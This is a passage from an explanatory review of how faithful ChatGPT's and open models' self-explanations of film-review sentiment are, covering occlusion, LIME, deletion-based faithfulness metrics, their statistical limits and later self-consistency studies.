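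LIME did better when they used it to explain simple classifiers they fully understood, such as one that checks whether a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". It gave high scores to those words and scores near zero to the rest. But their analysis covers only classifiers that depend on which words a text contains and how often, while ChatGPT also takes word order into account.

### Predictions that do not move

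Occlusion and LIME both need predictions that change when words are removed, but ChatGPT's often did not. The occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6 per cent of words under E-P and 54.5 per cent under P-E. A sentence of average length therefore has about three words with a nonzero score under E-P and about eight under P-E.

Huang and colleagues show how the prediction for one short review changed under E-P as they deleted more and more words. The full review, "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", had a prediction of 0.90. Deleting "ever" changed nothing. Deleting "greatest" as well lowered the prediction to 0.80, and it was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. Deleting "One" then lowered it to 0.50. In this sequence, deleting "One" changed the prediction three times as much as deleting "greatest", which is hard to take as a sign of what makes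 the review positive.

They offer two explanations. ChatGPT could probably infer the missing word and treat the gap as a typo. Its training had also aligned it with human habits, which include ignoring such typos when judging what a sentence means. They tested neither explanation, and the two would be hard to separate, since a person who overlooks a missing word has usually filled it in without noticing.

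Neither explanation accounts for why zeros were much more common under E-P, since the model and the sentences were the same for both prompts. Under E-P, the model may have based its confidence on a list of rounded scores, which would change little when one word was removed. Rounding alone can also produce zeros, because a real shift disappears if it is smaller than the gap between the numbers ChatGPT tends to write.

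Some of the zeros may be correct. If a review calls a film both superb and brilliant, either word alone may be enough for a positive prediction, so removing just one would not change it. Occlusion then gives both words a score of zero. LIME can do better here because some of the texts it samples lack both words.

Earlier classifiers were not very sensitive to single words either. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, on the film-review treebank. It classified 87.8 per cent of the sentences correctly, and deleting one word lowered its accuracy by only 3.5 points. The texts LIME generates, which are missing half their words on average, lowered it by 16.4 points. A classifier like this outputs a probability that can shift slightly while the label stays the same, so its occlusion scores still rank the words. ChatGPT lacked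 this gradual response, so most of its ranking came from breaking ties.

LIME changed ChatGPT's predictions more than occlusion did because it deleted more words. As a result, its coefficients depend partly on ChatGPT's predictions for broken text that no reviewer would write.

### Ways to take out a word

Huang and colleagues deleted the word and closed the gap, leaving other ways of removing words to future work. Deletion often makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the prediction may change because the sentence is broken rather than because the word mattered.

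Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, replaced words with the marker [REDACTED] for this reason. Their prompt told the model that the paragraph could contain redacted words, and it allowed the answers "neutral" and "unknown" as well as "positive" and "negative". This let the model decline to guess, whereas Huang and colleagues had pressed ChatGPT to guess. Because the extra instruction would make a new classifier, Madsen and colleagues used the same prompt for the original and redacted text. The instruction barely changed the accuracy of the open model Llama 2 70B on ordinary classification, whether it mentioned [REDACTED] or [REMOVED].

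They also checked whether the marker itself confused the models. In one experiment, a program replaced the words the model had listed with the marker, and in another, the model wrote out the redacted paragraph itself. The results were similar, which they take as evidence that the marker doesn't confuse the models, since text a model has written should not be unusual input for it. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because a model can write unusual text when asked.

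A mask token is a special symbol that some models learn to read as a blank, unlike a marker written in plain letters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes replacing "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, and argues that this removes the word's meaning without introducing artefacts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) rejected mask tokens for models that generate text one token at a time, because the tokens produced degenerate outputs. Mask tokens suit BERT, which learned by filling them in, but their effect on a chat model needs checking before anyone relies on them.

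Another approach, input marginalization, uses BERT to fill the gap with likely words, runs the classifier on each version, and averages the predictions, weighted by BERT's probability for each word. The sentences are then fluent, but Pham and colleagues found that a word BERT can easily predict from context scores about zero with any classifier. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. With "stepping" blanked out, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so nearly all the altered sentences are identical to the original and the word scores about zero. Pham and colleagues randomized part of their classifier's weights three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49 per cent of the time on the treebank, so the problem affects many words.

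Occlusion on ChatGPT may have the same flaw, if Huang and colleagues are right that the model fills in missing words on its own. Deleting a predictable word would then be like leaving it in. Occlusion would measure how much the word added to what ChatGPT could guess from the rest of the text, so a score of zero would not show that ChatGPT had ignored the word.

Replacing words instead of deleting them looks more useful for LIME, which removes many words at once. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps, the new scores picked out words that were slightly but consistently more useful to a retrained classifier, although they matched human highlights no better. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent replacements and reports mixed results for sentiment. On two measures of explanation quality, it beat Partition SHAP by 0.681 to 0.529 (area under the ROC curve) and lost by 0.425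 to 0.455 (a measure based on precision and recall). The paper also suggests that sentiment calls for precise edits such as flipping an adjective. But replacing "good" with "bad" measures the difference between the two words' effects, which may be much larger than the effect of including "good" in the first place.

The choice also affects later tests of the explanations. Pham and colleagues scored the deletion and replacement versions of occlusion on the treebank by removing the top-ranked words and tracking the classifier's confidence. Each version scored better when the test removed words the same way it did, either by deleting them or by having BERT replace them. Huang and colleagues deleted words both to compute occlusion and LIME and to test them, which probably gives those methods an advantage over ChatGPT's self-explanations, which it wrote without deleting anything.

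Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing words can matter on seven open models. They kept the top-ranked fifth of the words in each attribution, then either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. Switching from deletion to replacement changed whether the result counted as positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. Deletion tended to make the attributions look better on single film-review sentences, but usually made them look worse on whole reviews. For one Llama model on whole reviews, the kept words beat 71 per cent of random sets under deletion and 92 per cent under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a measure of how uncertain the method is.

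### Reading the probabilities directly

With an open model, a researcher can replace the stated confidence with the probability of the label token. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses the occlusion formula in this form, with [REDACTED] in place of the word:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₋w)

Here ŷ is the label the model chose for the full text, so a positive score always means support for that label, even when the label is negative. Using continuous probabilities removes most of the ties and the need to convert confidence in a negative label.

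Some researchers use the logarithm of the probability instead, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). This doesn't change how occlusion ranks the words within a text. Every word's score measures the drop from the same f(x), so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on either scale. The ranking can change under LIME, because fitting a linear model to log probabilities gives different coefficients.

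Token probabilities solve the rounding problem, but a model can still infer a removed word, and the effect of removing one word can still depend on another. Token probabilities also give nearly every word a nonzero score, even when removing it shifts the probability by only a thousandth for no meaningful reason.

The 2025 experiments also indicate how often one word decides a label. The researchers computed these scores for two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 short texts from the Sentiment140 dataset. Redacting the top-scoring word changed the label in 34 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. When there are only two labels, redacting the top-scoring word brings the model closest to switching labels, so if the label does not change, redacting any other single word should not change it either. So for about two-thirds of the texts, no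 one-word explanation could have passed a test that requires the label to change.

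## Scoring faithfulness by deleting words

Huang and colleagues scored each explanation with five deletion tests, which differ in how many words they delete and what counts as a change. The formulas and code came from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which had run the same tests on an older classifier. Yilun Zhou co-wrote both papers. The earlier one contains good reasons to be cautious about the later one's results.

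### Five measures

Let x be a review with L tokens (words and punctuation marks), ranked by the explanation's scores. In Zhou and Shah, f(x) is typically the probability of the label being explained, so a fall in f means less support for that label, even when the label is "negative".

*Comprehensiveness* is the average drop in the prediction as a tester deletes the top-ranked token, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left:

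comp = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l tokens)], with l running from 0 to L

A high value is good. The sum includes the untouched review, where l is 0 and the drop is zero. *Sufficiency* starts from an empty text and puts tokens back, the most important first:

suff = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(the top l tokens alone)], with l running from 0 to L

Here a low value is good, because the first few words of a faithful explanation should restore most of the prediction.

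*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) had defined both measures for a rationale, a fixed set of words that a model offers as evidence. To measure comprehensiveness, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the rationale, and to measure sufficiency, they deleted everything else. For methods that score every word, they averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Zhou and Shah's version goes one token at a time, which suits short sentences.

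Two more measures use only the label. The *top-word flip rate* is the share of reviews whose label changes when the tester deletes only the top-ranked token. The *fraction to flip* is the number of tokens the tester must delete, in rank order, to change the label, divided by L. It is 1 if the label never changes, and lower values are better.

To compute the *deletion rank correlation*, the tester deletes each token on its own, records the drop, and compares the order of the drops with the order of the explanation's scores. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Zhou and Shah also tried a sixth measure, based on putting words back, but a random ranking scored better on it than every real method. They traced this to a flaw in the measure, and Huang and colleagues did not use it.

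### One review, word by word

The review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" has ten tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. These are ChatGPT's predictions under the E-P prompt as the researchers deleted one token after another:

| Tokens deleted | Latest token deleted | Prediction | Drop from the full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | ever | 0.90 | 0 |
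| 2 | greatest | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | family-oriented | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | fantasy-adventure | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | One | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6 | full stop | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 7 | movies | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | of | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 9 | the | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The nine drops add up to 2.3, an average of about 0.26. The full formula also includes the untouched review and the empty text. If ChatGPT would also give the empty text 0.50, comprehensiveness is 2.7/11, or about 0.25.

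This review could hardly score much higher than that, even though the scale seems to run to 1. If a perfect ranking brought the prediction down to 0.50 with the first deletion and it stayed there, comprehensiveness would be 4.0/11, or 0.36. A ranking could score higher only if the model rated some of the leftover fragments as negative.

The first deletion does not flip the label, so the review counts as 0 towards the top-word flip rate. The fraction to flip is 0.5, because the label changes only after five of the ten tokens are deleted. The prediction has then fallen to exactly 0.50, which favours neither label but counts as a flip because a prediction must be above 0.5 to be positive. If the rule were "0.5 or above", the label would not flip anywhere in the table, and the fraction would be 1 unless the empty text changed it.

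The rule also counts a score of 0.50 as negative, so reaching 0.50 after words are deleted is a flip for a positive review but not for a negative one. This could affect many reviews, because ChatGPT often gave round numbers and 0.50 is an obvious score for a text with no evidence of sentiment.

The table doesn't have enough data to calculate the other two measures. Sufficiency requires a separate sequence that starts with only the highest-ranked word. The rank correlation requires ten single-word deletions, and the table has only one, of "ever", which changed nothing.

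The top-k explanations have no scores, so they need simpler measures. The tester deletes all k words at once, or keeps only those k words:

comp@k = f(x) − f(x without the k words)

suff@k = f(x) − f(the k words alone)

The third measure is whether deleting all k words flips the label. For a ten-token review, k is 2. If the list were "ever, greatest", comp@k would be 0.10 and the label would stay the same. Huang and colleagues also applied these measures to the full explanations by taking the k words with the highest scores and breaking ties at random.

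### The scores

These are the averages over 100 reviews for the full explanations:

| Prompt and method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Top-word flip rate (high is good) | Fraction to flip (low is good) | Rank correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-P, occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| E-P, LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
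| E-P, self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| P-E, occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| P-E, LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| P-E, self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

Huang and colleagues concluded from these figures that self-explanations perform "on par" with the older methods. Under P-E, self-explanation matches LIME on comprehensiveness and the fraction to flip, and it beats occlusion on both. But deleting its top-ranked word flipped the label in only 7 reviews, against 10 for LIME and 14 for occlusion. ChatGPT seems to have ranked words reasonably well overall but been worse at identifying the most important one.

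Comprehensiveness was higher under P-E for occlusion and LIME as well as for ChatGPT's self-explanations, so the increase does not mean that ChatGPT explained itself better there. The P-E classifier's predictions probably just changed more when words were deleted.

On the top-k measures, self-explanation does a little worse. "Top-k list" here means ChatGPT's reply to the top-k prompts:

| Prompt and method | comp@k (high is good) | suff@k (low is good) | Flip rate for k words (high is good) |
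|---|---|---|---|
| E-P, occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| E-P, LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| E-P, self-explanation | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| E-P, top-k list | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| P-E, occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| P-E, LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| P-E, self-explanation | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| P-E, top-k list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

LIME does better than the full self-explanation in all six comparisons. The gap is clearest on comp@k, where LIME scores 0.17 against 0.11 under E-P and 0.18 against 0.11 under P-E. The plain lists do better than the full self-explanations on sufficiency, where they also do better than LIME by 0.01, but LIME does much better than the lists on comp@k. The unnatural format of the full explanations may therefore have done some harm, as the researchers feared, but no method was clearly best once that format was dropped.

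### How much 100 reviews can show

Flip rates are the easiest scores to check for chance variation because each review's prediction either flips or doesn't. A rate p measured on 100 reviews has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). For the P-E top-word flip rates, that is 0.026 for self-explanation, 0.030 for LIME and 0.035 for occlusion. The gap between self-explanation and occlusion is 0.07. Its standard error would be 0.043 if the samples were independent, so a gap of that size would often arise by chance.

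The gap between LIME and self-explanation is even smaller. LIME's flip rate is 0.03 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.11, so either method could have the higher true rate. All the methods explained the same reviews, so comparing them review by review would be more precise, but the paper reports only averages.

Calculating the standard error for comprehensiveness requires the standard deviation of the individual scores, which the paper does not give. If it were 0.25 (a guess), each average would have a standard error of 0.025, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of 0.035. LIME's lead of 0.07 on comp@k under P-E would then be two standard errors. That lead is the best candidate for a real difference between LIME and self-explanation, as most of the other gaps between them are 0.04 or less.

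Huang and colleagues also say there is "no clear winner", which is a fair description of this result. "On par" is a stronger claim because it suggests that the methods are about equally faithful, and a substantial difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. They raise a similar doubt about whether the tests can distinguish good explanations from bad ones when ChatGPT's predictions hardly change.

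Huang and colleagues' tables have no row for randomly ranked words, so a score of 0.19 could be good or no better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues included such a row in 2019 because the scores depend on the underlying model. On their film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and a random ranking scored 0.058.

A random ranking must have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency on average, whatever the model. Deleting the top l tokens of an L-token text leaves a random set of L − l tokens, and keeping only the top l leaves a random set of l. As l runs from 0 to L, both procedures produce random sets of every size from 0 to L. Zhou and Shah's random ranking scored 0.218 on comprehensiveness and 0.212 on sufficiency.

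So subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a score that is zero for a random ranking and positive for a better one:

| Method | E-P | P-E |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| LIME | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Self-explanation | −0.06 | 0.05 |

Under P-E, LIME and self-explanation do slightly better than a random ranking. Under E-P, all three methods do worse than random. Some of this may be sampling error, but −0.11 is hard to attribute to chance. A method that measures the effect of deleting words should also do at least as well as a random ranking in a test that deletes words. Even if the three methods are on par under E-P, they may all be too poor to be useful.

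### Measures that a method wins by construction

Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can beat occlusion on two of the five measures. Occlusion ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the prediction most, so if any single deletion can flip the label, deleting that word will. The rank correlation compares an explanation's scores with the drops in the prediction from single deletions. Occlusion's scores are those drops, so its correlation is 1.

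Occlusion's lead on the top-word flip rate in Huang and colleagues' table is thus no evidence that it is more faithful in general, but its result does give an upper limit on that rate. Under E-P, only about 18 of the 100 reviews had any single word whose deletion could flip the label, and self-explanation ranked such a word first in 16 of them. Under P-E, it did so in 7 of 14. Compared with the upper limit, the E-P result looks much better than a flip rate of 0.16 alone suggests.

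Occlusion should have a rank correlation of 1, but it scored 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties, since most single deletions changed nothing and they put tied words in random order. Ties do lower the correlation, but they shouldn't eliminate it. In an 18-token review where three words have positive occlusion scores and the other fifteen have zero, the three stay at the top of both lists even if the program reshuffles the fifteen for each list, so the expected correlation is still about 0.42.

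A mismatch between two measurements could explain both this and the negative differences under E-P. If occlusion measured the drop in *positive* sentiment while the tests measured the drop in confidence in ChatGPT's chosen label, every negative review would have its ranking reversed, and positive and negative reviews would roughly cancel out. The paper doesn't include separate results for the two kinds of review, which would show whether this happened. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have given different numbers when the researchers sent the same shortened text a second time.

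Zhou and Shah's results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they tested after someone had trained it on this same treebank, show what the measures look like when predictions change gradually:

| Method on RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top-word flip rate | Fraction to flip | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
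| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

In Zhou and Shah's study, the tests easily separate the methods, and all of them beat the random ranking. Huang and colleagues cite its flip rate of about 25 per cent to show how little ChatGPT reacted to losing a word, but that figure fits only occlusion and LIME, not the gradient method. They also give the rank correlation as "∼0.5%", where they must mean 0.5. When both models are tested with occlusion, deleting a single word could flip the label in 26 per cent of reviews for RoBERTa and in 18 or 14 per cent for ChatGPT. This gap is smaller than the 7 per cent flip rate for ChatGPT's self-explanations would suggest. The reviews also differed, as Zhou and Shah excluded sentences with middling ratings, which Huang and colleagues kept.

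Comprehensiveness scores cannot be compared between the two models even this roughly. ChatGPT's self-explanations scored 0.19 under E-P, below RoBERTa's random ranking at 0.218, but the two models have different upper limits. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that the highest score any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset.

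Small made-up models show that the score depends on the model as well as the explanation. Suppose a model adds up four clues worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them in the correct order gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. If the clues are instead worth 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the correct order gives drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mostly on one clue. Scores are lowest for models that need only one of two clues, because deleting the first changes nothing.

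Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest possible scores for each text and measuring where the explanation's score falls between them. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words can be deleted, which is impractical for texts longer than about a dozen words, so they estimate the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders.

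The same kind of search can produce explanations. Zhou and Shah built word rankings to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 on RoBERTa, above LIME's 0.682. They ask why anyone would use another method if the measure captured faithfulness. The usual answer is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

They checked this by planting clues in the reviews and retraining the model to depend on them. When the clue was a whole sentence added to the reviews with one of the two labels, the searched ranking put 92 per cent of the planted tokens at the top, against 84 per cent for LIME. When the clue was a choice between common words such as "a" and "the" in reviews of both labels, the searched ranking did slightly worse than LIME, at 60 per cent against 63. Optimizing for the measure therefore did less damage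 than Goodhart's law would suggest, but the explanation with the best score was not always the most faithful.

Models can also be trained to give self-explanations that score well on deletion tests. The training examples in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* use the word that occlusion ranks first as the explanation. If a model trained this way improves on a one-word deletion test, it has learned to predict the result of occlusion. That would be useful, but the improvement would not be independent evidence that the explanations are faithful in any wider sense.

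As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, ChatGPT had no such training. This makes the scores of its self-explanations more impressive than the roughly equal scores of methods built on deletion, at least under P-E, where the scores were above chance.

### Objections to deletion tests

Researchers still use these tests on language models. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes deleting the phrases that a model cites when it calls a prompt unsafe and measuring how far the probability of "unsafe" falls. The test deletes one phrase first, then two, three and all of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests do not suit language models at all, because the three assumptions behind the tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, do not hold for these models.

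The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so a change after a deletion may have nothing to do with the deleted word. Huang and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which should in theory prevent this variation, but according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it does not in practice. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, so rounding makes the results differ slightly.

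Modified software can fix this problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's version gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an open model but reduced its speed by about 61 per cent, and that another team later cut the loss to about 34 per cent. Someone testing a model on a company's servers can't install that software, but can send each unchanged review several times and measure how often the label flips. Deleting words has to flip the label more often than that to show an effect.

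The check matters more here than in ordinary use. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 vary little between runs, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly. Deleting the evidence from a review tends to push the prediction towards the middle, so this variation would be greatest near the point where the predicted label flips, and the tests count those flips.

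Deletion tests also assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that trivial changes, such as a missing comma or an extra space, can alter a language model's answer. Deleting "wonderful" changes both the evidence and the surface form of the text, and the test does not separate the two effects.

Deleting the same number of random words helps show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the surface of the text, because random deletions disturb it too. For RoBERTa, deleting a random word flipped the label in 3.4 per cent of reviews, while deleting occlusion's top word flipped it in 26.4 per cent, so surface damage explains little of the result. Sun includes a random baseline and removes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation. For ChatGPT, this control was needed more under P-E than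 under E-P. Under P-E, 45.5 per cent of single deletions changed its stated confidence, and it's hard to believe that nearly half the tokens in a review, including the punctuation, are evidence about the film.

Even when compared with random deletions, a faithfulness score can depend on the prompt's wording. Basu and Chakraborty tried five prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences from the treebank. The words picked out by the model's attention weights beat 73 per cent of random word sets with one prompt and 43 per cent with a shorter one. GPT-2 did little better than guessing with either prompt, so a stronger model might give steadier scores, but a score from one prompt still needs to be checked with a second.

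Herrewijnen and colleagues challenge the last assumption, that each word makes its own contribution, by pointing out that a model can answer from general knowledge when the evidence is gone. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. On two tasks that compare a claim with a text, hiding *every* word of the input changed fewer than 2 per cent of the labels from two small open models. The models mostly gave the same label regardless of the input, so no explanation could have passed a deletion test.

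But hiding every word also lets a tester detect the problem. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave the same models short biographies and asked for the person's medical profession, hiding every word changed 71 per cent of one model's labels and all of the other's. ChatGPT's film-review predictions seem closer to the biography case, since it classified most full reviews correctly and its confidence on the fantasy-adventure review fell to 0.50 once little of the text remained.

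Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that deleting words leaves unnatural text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) offers the most thorough solution, which is to train the model on texts with any number of words masked, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. Models like BERT are usually trained with only 12 to 15 per cent of the words masked, while a deletion test may mask all of them.

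Training changes the model, though. After Fayyaz and colleagues trained their models on the biographies, hiding the words an explanation named flipped fewer labels, whichever method had chosen the words. They suggest that the models had learned to use more clues and could manage without the hidden ones. Basu and Chakraborty argue that a method that trains a model to cope with damaged text tests how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood such text, whereas users need to know about the model they have. For ChatGPT in 2023, the remaining practical safeguard was a comparison with random deletions, which Huang and colleagues did not include.

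## Repeating the test on open models

Huang and colleagues had only ChatGPT's stated confidence to work with. Later studies of film reviews used open models, which anyone can download and run, and addressed this weakness in different ways. Madsen and colleagues used only the predicted label, while Stephanie Brandl and Oliver Eberle took a score from the model's token probabilities.

### Checks that use only the label

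In a *self-consistency check*, a model gives an explanation that implies how it should classify a changed text, and the researchers then ask it to classify that text. Madsen and colleagues tried this with three kinds of explanation on IMDB film reviews:

| Explanation | What the model writes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words that the sentiment depends on | The original label disappears once a program replaces those words with [REDACTED] |
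| Redaction | The whole review, with [REDACTED] in place of those words | The original label disappears |
| Counterfactual | The review, edited to have the opposite sentiment | The label changes to the opposite one |

Under the word-list prompt, the model must list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", with no limit on their number. The redaction prompt has the same condition, and under the counterfactual prompt the model must make as few edits as possible. Ideally, the model answers "unknown" when given a review with its chosen words redacted.

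Each check takes three separate chats, one to classify the review, one to explain it and one to classify the changed version. If the last two shared a chat, the model might give the new label only because an earlier message had asked for it. Separate chats also keep the classification prompt the same every time, which solves a problem with the 2023 prompts, where asking for an explanation changed the classifier. The drawback is that the explanation chat doesn't include the label the model is supposed to explain. The standard prompt asks what determines the sentiment of the review and doesn't mention a prediction.

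The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), all released in 2023. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI kept updating them, so nobody could have repeated the test on the same version. They also worried that OpenAI's licence could make them liable for publishing an unflattering result.

The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so chance variation in a pass rate is about a third of a percentage point, far less than in a sample of 100. The researchers discarded refusals and any review the model had misclassified. If they had kept the misclassified reviews, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could be asked to make it negative and pass without changing a word.

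### One review, three explanations

One of the reviews is of a film about Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw. The reviewer considers the story important to Australians but calls the film "awful" and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. He or she ends by calling it the worst film in a long time. Llama 2 70B classified the review as negative.

Its word list was "awful" and "worst". With both words redacted, the model still answered "negative", so the list failed to meet the condition in the prompt. Most people would probably have given the same answer, since the complaints about the setting and the accent were still there. "Awful" and "worst" may well have influenced the prediction more than any other words, but the check can't confirm this because the rest of the review was enough to support the label.

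When the model redacted the review itself, it removed Kelly's surname, "America" and "Irish", but left "awful" and "worst" in place. This redaction also failed the pass-or-fail check, though it has no words in common with the other explanation and is clearly worse. A graded measure would probably have scored them differently.

For the counterfactual, the model rewrote nearly the whole review, calling Kelly "an iconic figure" and the film "a must-see". The new label was positive, so the explanation passed, although the model had ignored the request to make few edits. Comparing the two versions shows that the model recognizes an enthusiastic review, but not which words made the original negative. A different prompt, which asked for the opposite of the current sentiment without naming it, produced a more useful edit. The model changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", though it also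 swapped Australia and America.

### Results on film reviews

The most faithful kind of explanation varied by model. Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists and Falcon 40B with redactions. Mistral's word lists passed far more often than any other model's, including those of Llama 2 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Larger models generally did better, and the smallest Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly on word lists. Falcon did not do well on counterfactuals at any size or on any task.

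Word lists and redactions are meant to give the same information in different forms, and Llama 2 70B did about equally well on both. But Mistral and Falcon 40B each had a clear strength in only one. Some of the difference may come from how well a model can copy out a long review while replacing words, which has little to do with how well it can identify what influenced its prediction.

Llama 2 70B's word lists were unfaithful on film reviews but faithful on two other tasks. In one, the model answered questions about where a character was in a short artificial story. In the other, it judged whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Madsen and colleagues note that the answer to a question about the stories depends on only two words, a person and a place. A film reviewer can state an opinion a dozen times, and a list has to cover every instance to pass the test. The failures on IMDB may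 therefore reflect how repetitive reviews are as much as any inability of the model to identify the words it relied on.

For the same reason, longer lists pass more easily, so Mistral's lead would mean less if its lists were also longer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses the same three kinds of explanation but limits each to a single word, so a model can't pass by naming half the text.

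Madsen and colleagues also varied the prompts for Llama 2 70B. They tried [REMOVED] in place of [REDACTED] and three "personas", which asked what the sentiment is, how "you" would classify it, and how a human would classify it. They thought the "you" version might matter if the model could predict its own behaviour. None of these changes made much difference on film reviews. For the Ned Kelly review, all six combinations of marker and persona produced the same list, "awful" and "worst".

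Llama 2 thus gave the same explanation for its own judgement as for a human's. This would be expected if it were only describing how people read reviews, but the explanation would also be correct if the model classified reviews on the same evidence as people do. The result therefore doesn't settle whether Llama 2 has any knowledge of itself.

### Why a failed check says less than a passed one

A failed check shows that one prompt produced one explanation that did not hold up. Another prompt might have produced a better one, and Madsen and colleagues say that their results cannot prove a model incapable of explaining itself. Trying several wordings makes this possibility less likely but does not rule it out. A good explanation can also fail the check, as may have happened with "awful" and "worst".

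A pass is harder to explain away than a failure, because if the model no longer predicts the same label once the words it named are redacted, those words probably mattered. However, the model might also have answered "unknown" because the review was full of gaps, and the study has no control in which a program redacts the same number of random words. A model could even pass by redacting the entire review, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that the model can exploit, which would make passes on redactions and counterfactuals less reliable than passes on word lists.

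Passing the test also doesn't show that the model examined its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains. They would still call such an explanation faithful. This seems right if faithfulness means accuracy about what determined the prediction, however the model arrived at the explanation. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that tests of this kind measure only a model's consistency, not its faithfulness.

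Users can't know which wording leads to a faithful explanation, so Madsen and colleagues still consider it a serious problem if even one natural prompt leads to an unfaithful one.

### Reading the probabilities of the answer

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the sentences in the 2023 study. They revised the paper in May 2026 with newer models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

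Their prompt offers two options, (a) for a negative review and (b) for a positive one in the English version, and tells the model to begin its answer with the letter. The probabilities of the two letters then give a finely graded prediction. In an invented example, the right letter has a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.04, a gap of 0.91. Masking "funny" changes these to 0.70 and 0.28, so the gap falls to 0.42. A self-consistency check would miss this effect because the label stays the same.

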